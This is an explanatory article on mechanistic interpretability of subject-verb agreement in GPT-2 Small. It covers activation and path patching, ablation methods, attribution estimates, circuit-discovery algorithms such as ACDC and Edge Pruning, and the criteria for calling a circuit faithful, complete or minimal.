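# Subject-verb agreement circuits in GPT-2, and whether they grow with sentence complexity

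## What is subject-verb agreement, and what would a circuit for it be?

Subject-verb agreement is the rule that a verb's form matches its subject's number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Language models, which are programs that predict how a text continues, follow this rule most of the time, although no programmer wrote it into them. Agreement has become a test case in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what computations a trained network performs. Researchers look for a circuit, meaning a part of the network that produces the behaviour. They often use GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models that OpenAI released in 2019, because it is convenient to analyse. It has about 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards.

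### The rule and its difficulties

In "Alice walks", the subject is singular and stands next to its verb. "Alice and Bob walk" is less simple. The name next to the verb, "Bob", is singular, but the subject is plural because "and" joins two names. In "The key to the cabinets is", the noun closest to the verb is plural, but the verb agrees with "key". Linguists call "cabinets" an attractor, a noun that stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. People sometimes write "the key to the cabinets are" by mistake, and language models sometimes make the same error.

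Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, explained why the rule is a good test of whether a network has learned anything about sentence structure. (LSTMs are an older kind of network that processes a sentence one word at a time.) The rule is simple, but any number of words can separate the subject from the verb. Their example "The building on the far right that's quite old and run down is" has ten words between the two. A model that predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words will fail when the subject is further back than that. Matching the verb to the most recent noun works at any distance, but it gives the wrong answer whenever that noun is an attractor.

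To choose the right verb form, a model needs a way to tell which noun is the subject of the coming verb. Knowing all the nouns and whether each is singular or plural would not be enough. "The toys of the boy" and "The toys that the boy" contain the same nouns and differ in only one word, but the next verb agrees with "toys" in the first ("are") and with "boy" in the second ("likes").

Agreement is also easy to score because the answer is one of two verb forms, and changing "key" to "keys" switches which one is right without changing the rest of the sentence. But ordinary text is a poor source of test sentences. Linzen and colleagues trained a network on only the nouns of Wikipedia sentences, in order, and it got around 95% of the verbs right, since sentences are often short and the subject is often right beside its verb. Circuit studies therefore tend to use sentences generated from templates,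 so that researchers can control what stands between subject and verb.

### How GPT-2 Small gets from "The keys to the cabinet" to "are"

GPT-2 Small first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The keys to the cabinet" has five. At each token's position, the model maintains a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts out as an encoding of the token and its place in the sequence. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every component of the model takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream is just the sum of the original encoding and the components' outputs so far.

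The components are arranged in 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads followed by one MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, so there are 144 heads in all. By convention, L11H7 means head 7 in layer 11, counting both from 0.

An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, and researchers say the head "attends" to the positions with high weights. It then extracts information from the stream at each weighted position, averages the results according to the weights, and adds the average to the stream at the current position. The attention weights show where the head takes information from, but not what information it takes. An MLP block works within a single position. It consists of many neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the stream and adds its own vector to the stream in proportion to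 the response.

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

For "The keys to the cabinet", the model predicts the next word at the fifth position, where the stream begins as an encoding of the singular noun "cabinet". Without attention heads, the model would have to rely on "cabinet" alone and would probably predict "is". At the second position, the stream encodes "keys", and MLP blocks can strengthen the part of that encoding that marks it as plural. In some layer, one or more heads have to take this information from "keys" and add it to the stream at "cabinet". They may also do this in stages, with one head copying the grammatical number to the position of "to" and another copying it from there.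 Later components can then respond to the plural signal at the fifth position by raising the logit of "are" and lowering that of "is".

### Three jobs

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, reduce this to three jobs that even the smallest agreement circuit has to do:

1. record the grammatical number of the subject;
2. carry it to the position before the verb;
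3. favour the verb form that matches.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found a fairly clean example of such a circuit in Gemma 2B, a Google model. They used activation patching, which replaces a component's output in one run with its output from another, on pairs of sentences that differ in the subject's number. In the early layers, the large effect on the verb came from patching the subject noun's position. Around layer 13, the number information reached the last position, mainly through one head, L13H7. A single neuron in that layer's MLP block then did much of the work of favoring the matching verb form. With a plural subject, the neuron's value is positive and it raises the logits of "are" and "were". With a singular subject, its value is negative and it raises the logits of "is", "has" and "was". Neurons in simpler MLP blocks like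 GPT-2's cannot take large negative values, so GPT-2 might need two neurons to do the same thing.

A circuit can do these jobs at more than two positions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the neurons in an agreement circuit for sentences with a prepositional phrase. In the middle layers, they found neurons that encode the noun's number at both the subject and the preposition after it. In very late layers, they found neurons that encode the verb's number at the last token.

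Sentences also differ in how much of each job they require. The simplest case in David Demitri Africa's *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) is the prompt "Alice", which should be continued with "walks" rather than "walk". The subject is the last word before the verb, so its number is already available where the model predicts the verb, and the second job almost disappears. The first job is harder in "Alice and Bob", because no single word has the subject's number and the model has to compute it from two names and a conjunction.

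A head that attends from verbs to their subjects does not necessarily do the second job. GPT-2 Small has four heads that consistently attend this way, and Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested whether they influence the model's output as expected. In prompts such as "The flower by the bed is", they forced all four heads to attend only to "bed" and compared the probabilities of "blooming", which suits the flower, and "made", which suits the bed. They scored the result on a scale where 1 means that the model continues as if the true subject were the only noun, and 0 as if the other noun were. The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the true subject still had more influence than the other noun. With these word pairs, the effect was not reliably larger than when they did the same to four randomly chosen heads.

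This experiment concerns the word after the verb, not the verb's own form, so it is indirect evidence about agreement. Still, the warning seems right, and results from Gemma 2B are consistent with it. L13H7, the head with the largest effect on the verb, attends broadly across the sentence, while L17H4, which has less effect, attends mainly to the subject.

### Circuits and the units for counting them

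*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), whose methods Africa's study borrows, defines a circuit by treating the model as a graph. The nodes are components such as heads or neurons, and the edges are the connections through which one component's output reaches another. A circuit is a subgraph that is responsible for some behaviour, so calling a subgraph a circuit is a causal claim. Researchers test this claim by ablation, which removes the information that a component supplies. If they ablate everything outside the circuit, the behaviour should remain.

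The definition leaves open what counts as a node. This choice, usually called granularity, greatly affects how big a circuit appears to be. For example, the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small for completing sentences with the right person's name consists of 26 attention heads, or 18% of the model's heads. Their paper reports 1.1% because it counts each head separately at each token position.

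The agreement mechanism that Yao and colleagues describe in pythia-1b is a good case for comparing units. The model is openly available and has 16 layers of 8 heads. Ten neurons at the subject's position strengthen the number signal, one head carries it to the last position, and eight neurons there affect which verb form the model chooses. They also found that nearly all of the head's contribution lies along a single direction in its 256-dimensional output.

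| Unit of counting | Size of the mechanism | Total available |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 1 | 128 in the model |
| MLP neurons | 18 | 131,072 in the model |
| Connections | 27 in the simplest drawing | depends on the drawing |
| Directions in the head's output | 1 | 256 |

The simplest drawing has ten connections from the first group of neurons to the head, eight from the head to the second group, and nine from the head and the second group to the logits. Direct connections between neurons would add to the total. The model and the mechanism are the same in every row.

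Other parts of pythia-1b also contribute to agreement. When Yao and colleagues replaced the activity of the 18 neurons and the head with its average, the model lost 78% of its preference for the right verb form. A second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal. They deliberately left these out to get a sparse description of the main route, so the count of one head is partly a result of that choice.

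Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, gives an even coarser description: in six models, including GPT-2 Small, agreement depends on a single direction in the residual stream of a late layer. At the other extreme, Arora and colleagues drew their circuit with 500 nodes. These descriptions are compatible, since one can describe the signal and another the parts that produce and use it. But a number such as 12 or 500 means little without its unit. Africa's study counts only attention heads, even though MLP neurons do most of the third job in Gemma 2B and pythia-1b.

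### Scoring the answer

The standard score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the incorrect one. Suppose that after "The key to the cabinets" a model gives "is" a logit of 12.0 and "are" a logit of 10.0. The logit difference is +2.0. Probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the logits, so the model gives "is" e² ≈ 7.4 times the probability of "are". If the logits were 10.0 for "is" and 11.0 for "are", the difference would be −1.0 and the incorrect form would be more probable. A difference of zero means the two forms are equally probable.

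In Schiffman's study, one model given the prompt "The key next to the cabinets" assigned a probability of 0.51 to "is" and 0.06 to "are", a logit difference of about +2.1. When Schiffman reversed the stream along the agreement direction, the probabilities became 0.01 and 0.75, a logit difference of about −4.3.

The logit difference compares only two words. After "Alice" alone, a comma or a surname may well be more probable than either "walks" or "walk", and the logit difference would not show it. Accuracy is cruder because it records only whether the difference is positive. A model that favours the right form by 0.1 and one that favours it by 5 both count as correct, even though a much smaller change can flip the first model's answer.

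### The question in dispute

For the prompt "Alice", Africa's search returned a circuit of 12 heads. It returned larger circuits for other settings, such as a second name, a negation or an opening word like "Surprisingly". When all the settings were combined, the circuit included 125 of the model's 144 heads. Africa concluded that the circuits expand as linguistic complexity increases.

That is plausible, but the three jobs do not require it. A harder sentence may well need extra heads to work out which noun is the subject. Once the model has recorded the subject's number, however, the same few components could carry it across two words or twenty. The component count can also change because of how the search is done, such as the choice of unit or the rule for when to stop adding heads. Whether the model uses more components on harder sentences is therefore an empirical question.

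## How does one measure what a single component contributes?

Counting the components that matter for a verb form requires testing each one, and Timkey and Linzen's experiment suggests that attention weights are a poor guide. Researchers usually change a component's output, let the rest of the model run as normal, and measure how much the logit difference changes. There are several ways to do this, and they can give different results for the same head.

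### Swapping one head's output

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in the property under study. Take "The key", which should continue with "is", and "The keys", which should continue with "are". Call the first one clean and the second one corrupted, although both are perfectly good English. In every run, take the logit difference (LD) as "is" minus "are". To measure a head H:

1. Run the model on "The key". Store every head's output and record the LD.
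2. Run the model on "The keys" and record the LD.
3. Run the model on "The keys" again, but replace H's output with the one stored in step 1. Every later component now works from the altered residual stream.
4. Record the new LD and compare it with the one from step 2.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, define the effect of the patch and its normalised form as

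effect = LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)

normalised effect = [LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)] / [LD(clean) − LD(corrupted)]

A normalised effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model favours "is" over "are" as strongly as it would if the input were "The key".

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the LD is +3.0 on "The key", −2.0 on "The keys" and −0.5 after the patch. The effect is −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5, and the normalised effect is 1.5 / 5.0 = 0.30. H's output alone moves the model 30% of the way from "are" to "is". The model still ranks "are" above "is", so accuracy would not change. The normalised effect can also be below 0 or above 1, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, because a patch can push the model the other way or overshoot the clean result. A patched LD of −2.5 would give −0.10.

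In this pair, the whole effect comes from H's output at the second position. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activations at "The" are identical in both runs and swapping them does nothing. In longer prompts, researchers can patch one position at a time to find where the information about grammatical number is. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens so that the positions line up.

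The result depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching only detects components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Some heads may help the model predict a verb after "The key", and they probably do the same after "The keys". Swapping their outputs would change very little, even if the model could not produce "is" without them. If the corrupted prompt were two random words instead of "The keys", patching would detect these heads too, and the circuit would look bigger.

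Some researchers have corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the encoding of the important words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the words and got different results. Noise made the peak effect two to five times higher when they looked for the MLP blocks that recall facts in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-2 Small, noise made head L0H10 look harmful on the name-completion task, although Wang and colleagues had found that the head helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the model's normal processing, and they recommend replacing words instead, for example changing "The key" to "The keys".

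The logit difference can also be misleading. The corrupted run starts with a strong preference for "are", so a patch that merely damages the model may bring the two verbs closer together. In the example above, damage that left them equally probable would score 2.0 / 5.0 = 0.40, more than H scored. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the score of each answer separately.

### Clean into corrupted, or corrupted into clean

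The steps above insert a clean output into the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and it tests whether H's clean output is sufficient to restore the preference for "is". In noising, the reverse procedure, one runs the model on "The key", inserts H's output from "The keys", and measures how much of the preference for "is" disappears. This tests whether H's clean output is necessary for that preference.

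Noising and denoising can give very different results. Suppose heads A and B both carry the subject's number to the last position, where a later component C favours "is" if at least one of them signals a singular subject. Noising either head alone has no effect, because the other still supplies the signal. Noising one component at a time would therefore find C but miss both heads. Denoising would find all three components, since a singular signal from either head is enough.

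Now suppose that C favours "is" only if both heads signal a singular subject. Noising either head breaks the behaviour, so noising finds all three components. Denoising either head alone doesn't restore the behaviour because the other still has its corrupted value, so denoising finds only C. In both cases, patching finds one component or three in the same mechanism, depending on the direction of the patch.

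GPT-2 Small contains redundancy of this sort. When Wang and colleagues removed the three main heads that copy the right name to the output, other heads took over, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Compensation is usually less complete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite roughly 70% compensation from McGrath and colleagues' *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which would leave about 30% of a component's contribution visible when researchers disrupt it. That is often enough to notice an important head, but researchers could easily miss a minor one.

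Denoising also makes a late component's role hard to interpret, because its clean output already reflects everything that earlier components did with "The key". If patching one late head restores "is", earlier components may have computed the subject's number, and all the information may simply pass through that head.

### Following one route at a time

In activation patching, every later component can read the new output. A head in layer 5 might affect the verb directly, or through a head in layer 8, or both, and the total effect does not separate these. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, replaces only what travels from a chosen sender to a chosen receiver. It takes four runs:

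1. Run the corrupted prompt and store all activations.
2. Run the clean prompt and store all activations.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output from the corrupted run, but hold every other head at its clean output. Record the input that the receiver would get.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value. Later components respond as normal, and the LD shows the effect of that route.

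A simple example has three components: an early head A, a later head B, and the output O, where the model computes the logits. A can affect O directly or through B. The table shows invented values for how much the LD changes when corrupted information replaces clean information, assuming that the effects add up.

| How the components interact | Patch everything A sends | Patch only A → O | Patch only A → B |
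|---|---|---|---|
| A sends the number to B, and B passes it on to O | −2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| A acts on O directly, and B reads A and reinforces it | −2.0 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| A acts on O directly, and B reads A and cancels it | 0 | −2.0 | +2.0 |

Activation patching cannot distinguish the first two cases. In the third, it misses A, even though A has a large direct effect on the verb. A similar effect may explain why Zhang and Nanda detected only one of the three main name-copying heads in GPT-2 Small when they patched single heads. They concluded that a full search needs path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

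In Wang and colleagues' version of path patching, step 3 freezes the other heads but recomputes the MLP blocks, so a route through an MLP block still counts as "direct". That makes sense for a study of heads, but it may hide a good deal about agreement. If neurons in GPT-2 Small promote the verb form, as they do in Gemma 2B and pythia-1b, path patching would attribute their effect to the head and leave them out of the circuit.

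Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. Consider a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream. For an input x, the final value is

x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x))

The input appears four times, once for each route through the network. Give each appearance its own label:

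x₀ + f₀(x₁) + f₁(x₂ + f₀(x₃))

One can test the claim that f₁ does not use f₀'s output by setting x₃ to the corrupted prompt and the other three inputs to the clean one. If the claim is right, the result stays the same. Activation patching on f₀ could not test this because it would change x₁ and x₃ together.

They tried the method on a well-known account of how models repeat a sequence from earlier in a text. The simplest version of the account has a few routes through two layers of heads. In a small model without MLP blocks, those routes explained 28.2% of what the second-layer heads contributed. Adding routes through other first-layer heads raised this to 48.6%. So a circuit diagram can be correct about the routes it includes and still leave out more than half of the effect.

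Path patching also takes a lot of computation. GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one is in an earlier layer than the other. Researchers usually work backwards, starting with the heads that affect the logits directly and then looking for heads that affect those. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, first discard heads that score as unimportant on a test that needs less computation, which reduced the total by 60% to 93%. One passage in their paper describes path patching as replacing a head's activations in the clean run without restricting the route, which is activation patching. People use the term loosely, so it helps to check what a study held fixed before relying on the label.

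### Zero, mean and resample ablation

When researchers ablate a component, they have to replace its output with something. Suppose H's output along one direction is 12 for singular subjects and 8 for plural ones (these numbers are also invented), and the prompt is "The key".

| Method | Value that replaces 12 | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | everything H adds along this direction |
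| Mean ablation | 10 | what varies between the reference prompts |
| Resample ablation, using "The keys" | 8 | what differs between the two prompts |

Zero ablation removes the subject's number, but it also removes the 10 units that H adds on average. Later components may rely on that constant amount, so removing it can make the model worse for reasons unrelated to number. Wang and colleagues suggested this might be why their zero-ablation results were noisy. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for interpretability, treats zero ablation as out of distribution by construction, since the value 0 has no special status for the model.

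Mean ablation keeps the constant part, but its effect depends on which prompts are averaged. If all of them had singular subjects, the mean would be 12 and the ablation would remove no information about number. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, because averages over their own test prompts would have preserved information that helps with the task. They also averaged within each sentence template, because the same position can hold a noun in one template and a verb in another. Even a well-chosen mean can be a value that the component never normally produces, as in the example, where H never outputs 10 on a real sentence.

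Resample ablation inserts a value that H produces on another prompt. If researchers choose that prompt deliberately, such as "The keys", this is the same operation as noising. If they draw it at random from a balanced set, it will have a singular subject half of the time, and in those cases the replacement will remove hardly any number information. Choosing the opposite number each time replaces the singular signal with a plural one instead of only removing it. If later components respond proportionally, the effect will be twice that of mean ablation, because the step from 12 to 8 is twice the step from 12 to 10. A head might therefore pass a fixed cut-off under resample ablation and fail it under mean ablation.

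The inserted value may be normal for H, but its combination with the model's other activations often isn't. After the swap, the stream still encodes the singular word "key" while H signals a plural, and ordinary text may never put the model in that state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that patched states often differ from natural ones across a wide range of methods. Patching estimates also include interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and inserted activations, as shown by Vaidyanathan and colleagues (cited in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026).

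The results still have some value. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer swaps between similar prompts partly because such swaps tend to disturb the model less than zero or mean ablation. The choice of method also does not always matter. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) repeated their zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions.

### Estimating every effect at once

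Activation patching requires a separate run for each component. This takes little compute for the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, but it is less practical for the model's 36,864 MLP neurons or for larger models. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives the example of patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, which would take 120,000 runs.

His shortcut uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the LD changes as each number in a component's output changes. A model can compute the gradients for all its components in a single backward pass, the same operation that training uses. Attribution patching runs the clean prompt, runs the corrupted prompt, and makes one backward pass on the corrupted run. It then estimates each effect as

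estimated effect = (clean output − corrupted output) · gradient

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Suppose H's output were only two numbers long, with a difference of (2.0, −1.0) and a gradient of (0.5, −0.2). The estimate is 2.0 × 0.5 + (−1.0) × (−0.2) = 1.2, compared with a true effect of 1.5 in the earlier example. Nanda put the saving for GPT-2 XL at about 30,000 times.

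The estimate assumes that the LD changes at a constant rate from the corrupted output to the clean one. This is often reasonable for a small change. But a neuron may be inactive on the corrupted prompt and switch on halfway to the clean one. The gradient at the start is then zero, so attribution patching gives the neuron a score of zero even though it matters.

EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) deals with this by sampling the gradient at more than one point. Edge attribution patching scores the connection between two components by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input, which gives a fast estimate of a direct path patch. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) added integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several blends of the corrupted and clean inputs. Suppose the LD is flat for the first half of the path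 between the two inputs and rises at a rate of 4 for the second half. The true effect is 2, but the gradient at the start gives an estimate of 0. Ten evenly spaced points give five gradients of 0 and five of 4, which average to 2. The method requires a gradient computation for every point.

Relevance patching, or RelP, needs only one backward pass. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a network's output score among the parts that produced it. In GPT-2, this means treating two quantities as constants: the number by which the model divides the stream to rescale it before it enters a component, and the factor by which each neuron multiplies its input, which normally depends on that input.

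They compared both estimates with true activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts from the name-completion task. The table gives Pearson correlations, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship between the estimates and the true effects, and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Model | What they patched | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | residual stream | 0.753 | 0.968 |
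| | attention outputs | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| | MLP outputs | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Medium | residual stream | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| | attention outputs | 0.961 | 0.982 |
| | MLP outputs | 0.551 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 Large | residual stream | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| | attention outputs | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| | MLP outputs | 0.006 | 0.956 |

RelP does much better than attribution patching on MLP outputs. In the table, attribution patching is ahead only on attention outputs in GPT-2 Small, and only slightly. This fits Nanda's experience that attribution patching, his method, works well for small pieces such as the output of a head and badly for the whole residual stream. None of these numbers come from agreement prompts. A high correlation also mostly reflects the components with large effects, so the order of the weak ones could still be wrong, which matters when a study has to decide which components to include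 in its circuit.

RelP's advantage may also not carry over fully to bigger models. On Qwen2-7B, its correlations fell to between 0.55 and 0.62, though attribution patching did worse. Li and Subramani applied EAP-IG and RelP to six tasks, none of them agreement, in newer models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. The two methods' rankings of components had an average correlation of only 0.36. When they built circuits from the top-scoring heads and MLP blocks, only 23% of the components that appeared in either method's circuit for a task appeared in both. The overlap between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks was higher, at 56%.

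Nanda recommends using attribution patching to find candidates, then testing the best ones with activation patching. GPT-2 Small has only 144 heads, so researchers can skip the first step and patch them all.

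## How is a small circuit chosen, and when may it be called minimal?

Once researchers can measure what each head contributes, they still have to decide which heads belong in the circuit. They cannot test every possible circuit, because each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads is either in or out, which gives 2^144, or about 2 × 10^43, combinations. A computer that tested a billion per second would need about 7 × 10^26 years. Even if researchers knew that the circuit had exactly 12 heads, there would be about 10^17 candidates.

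The problem also appears in small networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a search for perfect circuits in networks trained to compute logic gates. The number of candidates grew so quickly that the search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network's components.

Every practical method therefore takes a shortcut, and the circuit it returns depends partly on which one.

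### Adding heads, deleting connections, training a mask

Greedy addition is the simplest shortcut:

1. Patch each head on its own and measure its effect on the logit difference.
2. Sort the heads from the largest effect to the smallest.
3. Ablate all the heads, then restore them one at a time in that order.
4. Stop when the restored heads reproduce a chosen share of the full model's logit difference.

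For GPT-2 Small, this takes 144 patching experiments and at most 144 tests of a partial circuit. In larger models, methods such as EAP-IG or RelP can estimate the scores.

The number of heads in a circuit depends on how they are ranked. Andersen and colleagues compared two ways of scoring heads on prompts like "So Emily is such a good friend, isn't", which the model should continue with "she". When they scored heads by the size of their weights and activations, they needed 87 heads to retain 73% of the model's performance. When they scored heads by the difference between their activations on clean and corrupted prompts, 38 heads retained 75%.

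ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) works in the opposite direction. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, designed it to start from the whole model and delete connections:

1. Sort the components from the output back to the input.
2. At each component, take the incoming connections one at a time. Replace what the connection carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
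3. Compare the predictions of the remaining graph with those of the full model, using the KL divergence. This is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is 0 when they are identical.
4. Delete the connection for good if the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ. Otherwise, put it back.

With G for the full model, H for the current graph and H′ for the graph without the connection, the rule is to delete if

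KL(G, H′) − KL(G, H) < τ

Suppose τ is 0.01 and the current divergence is 0.050. ACDC would accept a deletion that raises the divergence to 0.056, but reject one that raises it to 0.070. The rule limits the increase from each deletion but not the total, so many small increases can add up. A higher τ usually gives a smaller circuit.

In one test, Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on GPT-2 Small with prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the next two digits should be greater than 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand. It is less reliable elsewhere. Conmy and colleagues report that the results are very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts, and in one case the order of the deletions also mattered. They also tried ACDC on two tiny models that other researchers had compiled from known programs, so the right circuits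 were known. ACDC did badly when they patched in activations from corrupted prompts, but it recovered both circuits perfectly when they used zeros, despite the problems with zero ablation.

Edge Pruning treats the search as a training problem. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, froze the model's weights and gave each connection an adjustable number z between 0 and 1, called a mask. The connection then carries

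z × (current value) + (1 − z) × (corrupted value)

A connection works normally when its mask z is 1 and carries only corrupted information when z is 0. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to keep the KL divergence low, while a penalty pushes the share of removed connections towards a target. After training, a cut-off such as 0.5 determines which connections are kept. Because the masks are adjusted together, the method can account for connections that matter only in combination. But the researcher largely decides the size of the circuit by setting the target.

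On standard tasks in GPT-2 Small, Edge Pruning found circuits that had less than half as many connections as those found by earlier methods and matched the model equally well. The earlier circuits were therefore not the smallest possible, and Edge Pruning does not guarantee that its own are either. The method also scales well to larger models. In CodeLlama-13B, whose graph has 3.88 million connections, Bhaskar and colleagues used it to find circuits of roughly 1,500 connections that matched the model's performance on a logic task.

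### The indirect object identification circuit

The best-known circuit in GPT-2 Small is the one Wang and colleagues found by hand for a name-completion task they call indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", the name that appears only once. Over 100,000 such prompts, the right name's logit exceeded the other name's by 3.56 on average and was higher 99.3% of the time.

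Wang and colleagues sorted the circuit's 26 heads into seven classes:

| Class | What its heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token Heads | detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction Heads | detect the same repetition with the help of the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition Heads | carry this information to the last position, which reduces later heads' attention to "John" |
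| Name Mover Heads | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | take over the copying when the Name Mover Heads are ablated |

The circuit has three Name Mover Heads, four S-Inhibition Heads, two Negative Name Mover Heads, eight Backup Name Mover Heads, and nine heads across the other three classes. The number of backups is partly a choice, because Wang and colleagues ablated the Name Mover Heads and took the eight heads that then had the most direct influence on the logits.

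They also left every MLP block in place. Ablating all the blocks after the first destroyed the behaviour, so the 26 heads are not the whole mechanism. Any claim that such a circuit is minimal applies only to its heads.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and C∖K the circuit without a set of heads K. F(C) is the average logit difference when everything outside C is ablated.

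Faithfulness asks whether the circuit alone performs like the model. The measure is

|F(M) − F(C)|

and it should be small. For the 26 heads it is 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so people often say that the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness asks whether the circuit and the model still agree when the same heads are removed from both. For every set K of heads in C,

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

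should be small. If the model copes much better than the circuit without K, something outside the circuit must be making up for the loss. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. But when they searched greedily for the worst sets, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. So the circuit is not complete.

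Minimality asks whether every head in the circuit matters in at least some situation. For each head v in C, there should be a set K of other heads in C for which

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. In other words, after removing K, removing v as well should make a clear difference. Every one of the 26 heads passed with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is only about 0.04. This is a low bar, and the researchers could choose a different K for each head.

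### When either of two heads is enough

Allowing a set K matters when a model contains redundancy. In the earlier example, heads A and B both carry the subject's number, and either one is enough. Suppose the logit difference is 3 when at least one of them works and 0 when neither does, and the model's other 142 heads contribute nothing.

| Heads removed | Logit difference of the full model | Logit difference of the circuit {A} |
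|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 3 |
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

Individual ablation gives A and B the same score as all the useless heads, so greedy addition restores heads in an arbitrary order until it reaches A or B. If the order is random, the resulting circuit is perfectly faithful but contains 48 heads on average, 47 of which do nothing.

Greedy deletion avoids this. If it tests B first, it removes B because nothing changes, and later keeps A because removing A as well would destroy the behaviour. The circuit {A} is faithful, but it wrongly suggests that the model depends on A. It also fails the completeness test, which only a circuit with both heads passes. When K = {A} is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has nothing left and scores 0, while the model still has B and scores 3.

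{A, B} is minimal by Wang and colleagues' definition, because once B is gone, removing A makes a difference of 3. But A alone would be enough, so {A, B} isn't minimal in the ordinary sense.

The IOI circuit has the same ambiguity. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit with about half as many heads, leaving out the backup and negative heads. It came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full 26-head circuit did. But random sets K were enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete, whereas showing this for the 26-head circuit took a greedy search. For the same model and task, a researcher who wants only a faithful circuit could report about 13 heads, and one who also wants the backups could report 26.

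### Minimal is not the same as minimum

A circuit is usually called minimal if no smaller part of it can perform the same task. It is the minimum circuit if no smaller circuit anywhere in the model can perform that task. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four grades of minimality.

An invented model with five heads illustrates all four. Suppose the logit difference is the sum of the heads' contributions: P adds 3, Q adds 2, R adds 1, N subtracts 3 and Z adds nothing. The full model scores 3, and a circuit counts as faithful if it also scores 3.

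| Grade | Requirement, besides being faithful | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one particular head breaks it | P, Q, R, N, Z |
| Locally minimal | removing any single head breaks it | P, Q, R, N |
| Subset-minimal | removing any head or group of heads breaks it | Q, R |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer heads | P |

"Minimal" usually means subset-minimal, while "minimum" means cardinally minimal. Greedy deletion from all five heads removes Z and then stops at four, because removing any one of P, Q, R or N changes the score, even though P alone would be enough. N has the same role here as a Negative Name Mover Head in the IOI circuit.

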